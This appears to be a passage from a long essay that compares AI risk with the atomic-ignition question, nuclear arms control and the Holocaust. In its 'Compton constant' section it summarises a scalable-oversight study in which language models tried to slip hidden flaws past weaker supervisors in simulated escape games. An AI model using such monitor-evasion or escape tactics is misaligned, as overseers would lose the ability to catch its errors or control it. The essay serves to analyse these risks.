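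The 1946 calculation supports Bethe on this point. It gives a ratio between two rates of energy, and nobody can derive a chance of three in a million from that ratio alone. To get a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely the argument was to be wrong, and nobody seems to have found a wartime document containing such a judgement.

Bethe's later certainty also calls for some skepticism. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "impossible". In a magazine article, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken", but by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and played down the worries of 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, went further in *The Doomsday Machine*, arguing that the scientists had been more concerned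 than they later admitted. Wellerstein only partly agrees with him.

There is good evidence for Teller's question, Oppenheimer's journey and the calculations. Enrico Fermi offered bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Compton's limit comes from a single doubtful article, and later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, though they call the story apocryphal.

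### Expected deaths

Although the limit is doubtful, it can be used to compare the risk that Compton supposedly accepted with the risks that AI researchers describe. Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The table assumes a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945 and 8.3 billion in 2026.

| Chance that everyone dies | Source of the figure | Population | Expected deaths |
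|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million | Compton's limit as Horgan gives it | 2.3 billion | 770 |
| 3 in 1 million | Compton's limit as Buck gave it | 2.3 billion | 6,900 |
| 3 in 100,000 | Compton's limit as Engels and colleagues print it | 2.3 billion | 69,000 |
| 3 in 1 million | Buck's figure applied to 2026 | 8.3 billion | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 | The chance that some AI researchers give | 8.3 billion | 830 million |

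On Buck's figure, Compton was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so a planner who looked only at expected deaths would have accepted the risk to end the war a day sooner. Many people would find that conclusion absurd. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone, so 7,000 deaths was not a possible outcome of the risk. The calculation also leaves out all the people who would never have been born.

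A 10 per cent chance of extinction gives an expected toll about 120,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, since Compton's number was the highest risk he would tolerate, while the 10 per cent is a guess about what will happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give such odds also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, which many people might survive.

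Even so, these objections are not enough to bring AI within Compton's limit, which would require the chance of extinction to be more than 33,000 times smaller than 10 per cent. If the researchers exaggerate a thousandfold, the chance is still one in 10,000, or 830,000 expected deaths. To argue that AI meets the limit, a sceptic would need strong reasons to think extinction nearly impossible, as Bethe had for the ignition of the atmosphere.

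### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want researchers to calculate a comparable probability for AI. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. Current opinions vary too widely to be of much help. The computer scientist Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton treats loss of control as the default outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

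The group studied a plan in which a trusted AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The plan works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If three steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers estimated such chances by having language models play games in which one model tried to get something past another, such as a flaw hidden in a computer program. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is 400 points stronger should win about 91 per cent of the time. They predicted that supervision of a system 400 points stronger overall would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in a simulated escape and 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate before an AI judge. A judge who guessed would be right half the time,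 so the debate result is only slightly better than chance.

These figures are not estimates of the Compton constant, and the researchers do not present them as such. The games were simple, and the models schemed because their instructions told them to. Others could apply the method to more realistic tests, but for now the constant has no established value.

The researchers also considered what happens when people take the same risk repeatedly. If p is the chance of losing control each time and τ is the interval between occasions, the chance of still having control after time t is:

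P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10 per cent, the chance of keeping control every time drops below one half after seven occasions, and if p is three in a million, it does so after about 231,000 occasions. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but people may learn something from a success that makes the next attempt safer, or they may build a more powerful system that makes it more dangerous. Trinity, for example, showed that a bomb of its size would not ignite the air, but Wiescher and Langanke report that the worry persisted throughout the testing programme because larger bombs reduced the estimated safety margin.

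### Calculating without a settled theory

The ignition episode is a good precedent for calculating before acting, and AI developers could follow every step of it. Teller raised the worst case years before anyone could test a bomb, his colleagues took it seriously, and physicists went back to the question when they had better data or bigger weapons.

AI developers would find it much harder to copy the method of Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who deliberately exaggerated the danger in their calculations. The exaggeration was useful because physics gave them a rough worst case for each quantity. They knew the size of a nitrogen nucleus and could calculate the energy released by fusion from the masses involved. The reaction died out even under their worst assumptions, so it hardly mattered that they did not know the true values. AI developers have no theory that sets a comparable limit, so they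 can make pessimistic assumptions about an AI system but cannot show that those assumptions are pessimistic enough.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the argument that a system cannot escape control if it lacks the abilities it would need, just as the air could not ignite because no bomb could make it hot enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) ties the risk of losing control to "control-undermining capabilities" and judges that the systems of mid-2025 did not have enough of them. But tests can miss an ability that a system has, and their results do not cover the next model.

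A more recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds weak plausibility for most components of such a scenario and describes the probability as indeterminate. That is a reason to keep studying the problem, but it supports neither the claim that the disaster is impossible, as Bethe said of igniting the atmosphere, nor a figure of 10 per cent.

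### Who agreed to the risk

Almost no one alive in 1945 knew that anyone had asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, though everyone would have died if the physicists had been wrong. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders in Washington. Hitler, by contrast, did hear of a similar fear. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of the Earth becoming a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany failed to pursue a bomb seriously because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

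Secrecy kept nearly everyone from checking the physicists' judgement that ignition was impossible. Their best defence, that there was no risk for anyone to agree to, depends on that judgement being sound. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel prize later that year, complained to Bethe about plans for an underwater test. He wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. The secrecy lasted into the 1950s, when the scientists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge were not told directly why anyone wanted the data.

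Far more people know about the risk that AI researchers describe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. But no government has asked its citizens whether they accept this risk. The public can at least put pressure on governments and companies, which nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do before Trinity. To get informed consent, a company would also have to publish its safety tests and its reasons for going ahead, and let outsiders look for mistakes.

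## The Manhattan Project and the attempts at international control

The US Army kept all its work on the atomic bomb secret, including the question of whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, mainly to keep the weapon from other countries. People now cite the Army's programme, the Manhattan Project, in support of opposite policies on AI. Those who want the United States to build advanced AI before China treat the project as a race that a democracy had to win, while those who want limits on AI point to the scientists who tried to slow the work and to the plans for international control of atomic energy.

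### The race with Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use fission to build a bomb. By the early 1940s, scientists in the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany had realised that fission could be used to make a weapon, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Secrecy and Censorship*. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, and in its most expensive year it cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income.

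There turned out to be hardly any race, as the German army gave up its leading role in nuclear research in 1942. A second Common Dreams essay, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, emphasizes that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the American work got going. American officials could not have known this in 1942, so their fear was reasonable. It was harder to justify by the end of 1944, when captured papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

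American officials have nonetheless compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the project that would race to acquire advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

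Supporters of the AI race disagree about what lesson to draw from the Manhattan Project. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the lesson is to recruit talent and fund research steadily, and that China is applying it. On that reading, a US crash programme would copy the wrong part of the project.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a rich state can build a new technology quickly once it concentrates money and people on it, but poor evidence that the state will keep its lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the American project. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson from this for AI, which Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University summarises in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field. Ord argues that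 key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. A developer that put off its safety work until just before it had powerful AI would therefore have very little time to do it.

Ord's argument does well on the causal test, because people carry ideas out of AI companies much as they carried them out of Los Alamos. If anything, theft would be worse with AI. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors after its spies stole a bomb design, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product.

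### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Early in 1939, before he helped to start the American programme, Szilard tried to slow the science down by asking physicists in several countries to stop publishing work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway and the attempt collapsed, but American journals began to hold back papers in 1940. Szilard helped to keep out of print a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

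Katja Grace studied the campaign as a possible model for AI and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best. Hatz reports that Grace thought it had probably helped bring about later censorship and had made physicists think about how others might use their work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe are warier of secrecy, arguing that it can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and that it undermines the trust rivals need to cooperate.

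Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared himself to Szilard and recommends a history of the bomb to his staff, according to *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian news report from Digi24. The comparison is awkward because both sides of the AI debate can cite Szilard, depending on which period of his life they choose. He saw the danger before almost anyone and urged his government to build the weapon in case someone worse built it first, but in 1945 he tried and failed to stop its use on Japan.

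### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when powerful people took radical ideas seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt before the bomb was ready. In March 1946 a group working for the US State Department produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials who led it.

The report started from a weakness in inspection. If a country is allowed to mine and enrich uranium, inspectors have to work out what it intends to do with the product, and they may find out too late. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries with safer uses such as medical research. A country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules whatever reason it gave, and the others would have time to respond.

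Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His plan added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. By the end of the year, the plan had no real chance of succeeding.

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of international control to growing Cold War hostility, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, give more importance to the terms of the American proposal. They think Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that makes one country's lead permanent.

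That advice is sensible for anyone drafting a treaty, but it rests on a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the difficulty of learning from one. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any plan that let foreigners control it, so we can't know whether fairer terms would have worked in 1946. Everyone at the United Nations knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and they still could not agree. Their failure complicates a common contrast between AI, whose risks people dispute, and the bomb, which supposedly united governments.

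### The treaty and the inspectors

The eventual arrangement was more modest. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries could have nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, which promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree to this only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

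In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine do, and people who want an NPT for AI often treat the difference as the treaty's achievement. In September 2026 two experts disputed this in the magazine Foreign Affairs. In their essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian translation, they give other reasons for much of the restraint:

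- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, which included threats to withdraw military support.
- Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended.
- India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb, and the treaty could not stop them.

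The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, but this overstates their effect in Iraq. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a secret enrichment effort that lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites during those years but did not discover the effort. Iraq's history therefore supports both inspection and bombing less than the essay suggests.

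Still, pressure and treaties can work together. A government that threatens an ally over a secret laboratory is in a stronger position if the ally has signed a promise not to have one. The number of nuclear states may well be lower because of the treaty, but the gap between a 1963 forecast and the present number does not measure the treaty's effect.

### What 43 studies take from the nuclear case

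Hatz looked for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", then followed up the references. She excluded works that barely discussed a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued that existing treaties should cover particular uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 studies into four problem areas.

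| Problem area | Nuclear history that researchers use | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Discovery of fission, wartime secrecy, the Baruch Plan | A shock can briefly make radical proposals possible |
| International security | The arms race and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Limit things that inspectors can check |
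| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

Her main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ greatly. Researchers can borrow terms such as deterrence and stability, and learn what has failed. They can also propose something as drastic as an international monopoly over computing power without sounding absurd, because serious people proposed the same for uranium in 1946.

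Hatz is right that a comparison can supply vocabulary and prompt imagination without close similarity between the cases, but a lesson from failure requires them to be similar at least in the respect that matters. Anyone who predicts that an AI treaty will fail as the Baruch Plan did has to show that the same cause is present. Her selection also favours the conclusion that the comparison is useful, because a writer who thought it useless would have little reason to study a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it. Her finding concerns how researchers use the comparison, so it cannot show that their advice is good.

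She also notices that earlier studies tended to examine the 1940s, while many recent ones examine the IAEA, the NPT and later treaties. She suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers can finish studying it.

### Chips as fissile material

Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews would control the advanced chips used to train AI models, much as nuclear inspectors control uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one of these materials, few plants can produce them in the required form, and the IAEA tracks how much each plant holds. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb. Chips are also physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can therefore use chips to control AI in ways they can't use data or algorithms.

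Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed that only states with adequate domestic rules should be allowed to own powerful chips.

Sastry and colleagues note two limits to the comparison: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, which anyone can then copy. Another difference is that the same chips can train one model after another, whereas plutonium in one bomb cannot also be in another. Physics also largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a treaty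 that limited the number of chips would have to keep lowering the limit.

AI's general usefulness also makes the bargain behind the NPT hard to repeat. The treaty could offer power stations and medical isotopes to countries that gave up weapons, but AI has no comparable line between peaceful and dangerous uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as a guide, but it calls policy built on the nuclear comparison conceptually flawed, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

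Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspection. He thinks the difficulties might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. The history of the nuclear test ban suggests how far inspection could go. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the main difference between the American and Soviet positions was how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory. The Soviet Union offered three at most, and the United States wanted at least seven. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

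An AI agreement might develop in the same way. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, so governments could probably agree to limit or declare such sites. An agreement would probably not extend to what the chips inside are computing, because that is much harder to observe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states restrain one another without waiting for a treaty. Its concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes that states would wreck a rival's superintelligence project rather than let it finish, because a state that controlled a superintelligence might dominate all the others. It also assumes that the data centres and other infrastructure such a project needs are vulnerable to attack, and that each state, knowing this, will hold back from a bid for dominance. Hatz notes that the strategy also includes keeping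 dangerous AI from rogue actors and making the United States more competitive.

The plan resembles Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor more than the mutual assured destruction it is named after. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas the AI plan requires it to strike before a rival succeeds, using intelligence about how close the rival is. A government could easily mistake an ordinary training run for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one. Iraq's secret programme after 1981 also suggests that a state under attack may hide its work rather than abandon it.

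Seth Baum and colleagues applied deterrence to the same infrastructure but proposed nearly the opposite. They suggested that states threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI systems, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. Deterrence theory explains how a threat works, but not whether a state should protect a foreign data centre or threaten it with attack.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares two games that Cold War strategists used. In both, each side chooses whether to race or stop. The games differ only in how each side ranks the two worst outcomes.

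| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival stops | Best | Best |
| Both stop | Second best | Second best |
| Both race | Third | Worst |
| It stops and the rival races | Worst | Third |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Chicken, a side does better to stop if it is sure its rival will keep going. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better and finds it more frightening, since each side can raise the risk of a disaster that neither wants. Players who meet repeatedly in a Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, and he credits this for the Cold War's stability.

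The two tables of preferences also show what the choice between racing and restraint depends on. An American official who thinks Chinese dominance would be worse than the risks of a shared race faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one who expects the race to kill everyone faces a game of Chicken. We cannot determine which official is right from the nuclear record, because the answer depends on how dangerous advanced AI is.

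### How much was luck

According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck. The usual account credits arms talks, hotlines and careful deterrence with keeping Washington and Moscow from using their weapons for 81 years. The essay's evidence is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

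The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44). At 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 19 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept, though it does rule out very high figures. The risk was also not constant. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because of problems during the Cuban missile crisis, so the institutions improved even if they had avoided war until then by luck.

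Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, wants an AI treaty with inspections modelled on the nuclear agreements. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) objects that such comparisons treat the nuclear danger as already solved. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. Khanna's proposal may still be good, but the world's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that a similar treaty would be enough.

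### Private developers

Governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build most advanced AI. But Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in both. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that most Americans are uncomfortable leaving the decision to one person. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of what "Manhattan Project 2" implies.

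She also sees a limit to the comparison, since a launch order could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes the Foreign Affairs essay, which finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful and improvable technology to the public. The delay gives a company some chance to correct a mistake by withdrawing a model that runs on its own computers, unless it has already published the weights.

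In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Domestic control did come first in the United States. In August 1946, while the Baruch Plan was still under discussion, Congress gave the federal government ownership of all fissile material in the country. When American negotiators later offered to open nuclear plants to inspection, their government already controlled those plants. A government that signed an AI treaty today would first need the legal power to send inspectors into its own companies' data centres.

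## The Holocaust as a moral limit and a case of organised mass murder

The nuclear treaties restrict which weapons a country may own. After the Holocaust, governments also agreed that no state may commit genocide, whatever weapon it uses. In arguments about AI, people cite the Holocaust as a moral limit and as an example of how a modern state organised mass murder. They also use it to ask who is responsible when thousands of people each do a small part of the work.

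### The murder of six million Jews

Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators murdered six million Jews, nearly two out of every three in Europe. The Nazis claimed that Jews were an inferior race that would corrupt and destroy the German people. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction to the Holocaust*, the persecution grew more radical over twelve years. After Hitler took power in January 1933, his government excluded Jews from public life, and in 1935 it took away their citizenship. In 1941, Nazi leaders decided to kill all the Jews of Europe.

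The table uses figures from the museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* to show the number of Jewish victims by place and method. No single German document records every death, so researchers combined German reports with population studies and records that Jews kept during and after the war.

| Place and method | Jews killed |
|---|---|
| Five killing centres in occupied Poland, mainly by gas | About 2.7 million |
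| Mass shootings and related massacres in more than 1,500 places | About 2 million |
| Hunger, disease and violence in ghettos and camps | 800,000 to 1 million |
| Other violence, including executions and forced marches | At least 250,000 |

The Nazis and their allies also killed around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, at least 250,000 Roma, and 250,000 to 300,000 people with disabilities.

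### A crime defined by intent

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in 1944 from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. He wanted a name for what the Nazis were doing to the Jews and for earlier attempts to destroy particular groups. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders, used the term "crimes against humanity" instead and counted only acts committed after the war began in September 1939. The legal scholar William Schabas explains in *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* that this gap prompted Cuba, India and Panama to ask the United Nations to declare genocide a crime in peacetime too. The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948.

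The Convention defines genocide by a state of mind and a list of acts. The perpetrators must have an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. They must also commit at least one of five acts:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures meant to prevent births;
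- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

The drafters kept this definition narrow. They left out political groups and voted against including the destruction of a culture, except for the transfer of children. They also rejected a proposal to include driving people from their homes. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* calls intent the hardest element to determine, and adds that perpetrators must choose their victims for belonging to the group.

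The requirement of intent excludes accidents, however many people they kill. Suppose a chemical plant explodes and kills 100,000 people, all from one ethnic minority. The explosion is not genocide, because nobody set out to destroy the minority. This would be true even if the managers had ignored repeated warnings, because recklessness is not intent. But the Convention sets no minimum number of deaths. International courts have ruled that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, where they killed about 8,000 men and boys.

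In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges ruled nine to six against Myanmar over its army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. After considering evidence that included sexual violence and the targeting of children, the majority held that "the only reasonable inference" was that Myanmar had meant to destroy a substantial part of its Rohingya population.

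This strict test protects anyone whose conduct has another reasonable explanation, such as a malfunction. But Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that, according to the court, genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. A government that used AI to select members of a minority for killing could not clear itself merely by naming a military objective. It might instead claim that faulty software had chosen the victims, but that defence would weaken if officials kept using the system after seeing whom it selected.

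The court also considered the Myanmar army's Facebook posts. Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, an Israeli news report, recounts that the judges found some posts tried to encourage violence against the Rohingya. They were not convinced that the army had written them with the specific intent to destroy the group, so they rejected the claim of direct and public incitement to genocide. If the army's own posts fail this test, software that spreads such posts because they attract attention is even further from meeting it.

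The category of crimes against humanity covers some of what the Convention leaves out. Schabas writes that lawyers greatly widened it in the 1990s to include attacks in peacetime and on many kinds of group. It still concerns deliberate attacks on civilians, so it does not cover accidents either.

The Genocide Convention requires states to try to prevent genocide, even if they have no wish to destroy anyone themselves. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed in this duty over Srebrenica, though it did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide. The duty can apply beyond a state's borders, wherever the state has influence over the people responsible. A government that let its companies sell surveillance software to a regime it knew was preparing a genocide might therefore breach the Convention.

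### Bauman on modern bureaucracy

People who study AI want to know how the Nazis managed to kill so many people. The Polish-born sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) gave an influential answer. He argued that the Holocaust "was born and executed in our modern rational society" (quoted in Wolff, *Revisiting Modernity and the Holocaust*), and rejected the idea that it was a relapse into barbarism. Kurzweil (1991) quotes a blunter version, in which Bauman calls the murder "generated by bureaucracy true to its form and purpose".

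In Bauman's account, a large organisation divides its work into small tasks, such as drawing up a railway timetable. Officials judge themselves by how well they perform their tasks and leave the purpose to their superiors. Most of them never meet the people affected, who appear in the files as numbers. If the leaders then decide that their ideal society has no place for a certain group, the organisation can set about removing it much as it would carry out any other policy. Bauman considered modern civilisation necessary for the Holocaust but not sufficient.

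Bauman drew on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65 per cent of the volunteers went on to the highest voltage. Distance made cruelty easier, as Bauman said, but 30 per cent still went that far when they had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate.

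During the Holocaust, German units and local helpers shot about two million Jews. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that they often did so in daylight, in view of the neighbours. The historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, most of them middle-aged. In July 1942 their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Only about a dozen men stepped forward at once, and the others killed people face to face.

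Other critics object that Bauman says too little about why the victims were Jews. Krupa (2012), in *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, lists several, including the historian Yehuda Bauer, who gave the main role to ideology and the irrational side of Nazism. Railway administration explains how trains reached Treblinka, but not why anyone wanted to send them there. The sociologist Ray calls Bauman's critique of modernity "partial and fragmented".

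Bauman is most convincing about the deportations and the killing centres, which account for a little under half of the Jewish dead. His warning applies to AI programs that score people and leave an official to approve the scores, because they would divide the work further and put more distance between the official and the people being scored.

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a data system of this kind, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to watch a population that includes millions of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The system has flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity, and officials have detained some of them. China calls its policy counter-terrorism. The UN's human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It did not accuse China of mass murder, so the case more closely resembles the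 identification and confinement of Jews in the 1930s than their later murder.

### IBM's punch cards

In the 1930s, governments and large firms stored data as holes punched in cards, which machines could sort and count quickly. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, rented these machines to the Nazi state and sold it the cards. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), Edwin Black argues that the machines helped the regime identify Jews, run the railways and manage forced labour, and that IBM's head, Thomas Watson, kept up the business because it was profitable.

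Some of the facts are damning. Hitler's government gave Watson a medal in 1937, and he did not return it until 1940. In *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who admires Black's book, retells an episode from September 1939. After the invasion of Poland, Dehomag wanted some advanced machines that belonged to IBM's Austrian company. Watson resisted only because he hoped to get the last 10 per cent of Dehomag in exchange, and he eventually gave way.

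IBM replied to Black in 2001 that the use of its machines had been public knowledge for decades, and that the Nazi authorities had taken control of Dehomag before and during the war. Cantrill finds it hard to believe that IBM did not know what its machines were for. He writes that the company kept track of them through Switzerland and recovered both the machines and the profits after the war. This is good evidence that IBM knew where its machines were, but weaker evidence that managers in New York knew what each customer was counting.

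Another dispute is over how much difference the machines made. Black compares the Netherlands, where the Germans killed about 73 per cent of the Jews, with France, where they killed about 25 per cent. He points out that the Netherlands had efficient population records, while in France René Carmille, who ran the punch-card service, secretly worked for the Resistance and held back information about Jews.

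The comparison does not pass the causal test well, because the countries differed in other ways that could explain the gap. The Netherlands is small and flat, with few places to hide, and committed Nazis governed it. German troops did not occupy southern France until November 1942, and the French authorities became less willing to hand over Jews who were French citizens. The Dutch also relied heavily on ordinary paper registers and an identity card that was very hard to forge. In the occupied Soviet Union, the killers did not need punch cards, because local people could tell them who was Jewish.

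Black himself accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. A reasonable conclusion is that good records helped the Nazis find more of their victims in some countries, and that punch cards were one of several ways to keep such records.

AI could help a regime identify people to persecute more than punch cards did. A census records only what people report or what officials already know, but officials could use a program to guess a person's religion or ethnicity from their face, name, friends or the places they visit. Some of these guesses would be wrong, though the regime might not care. In June 2020 IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

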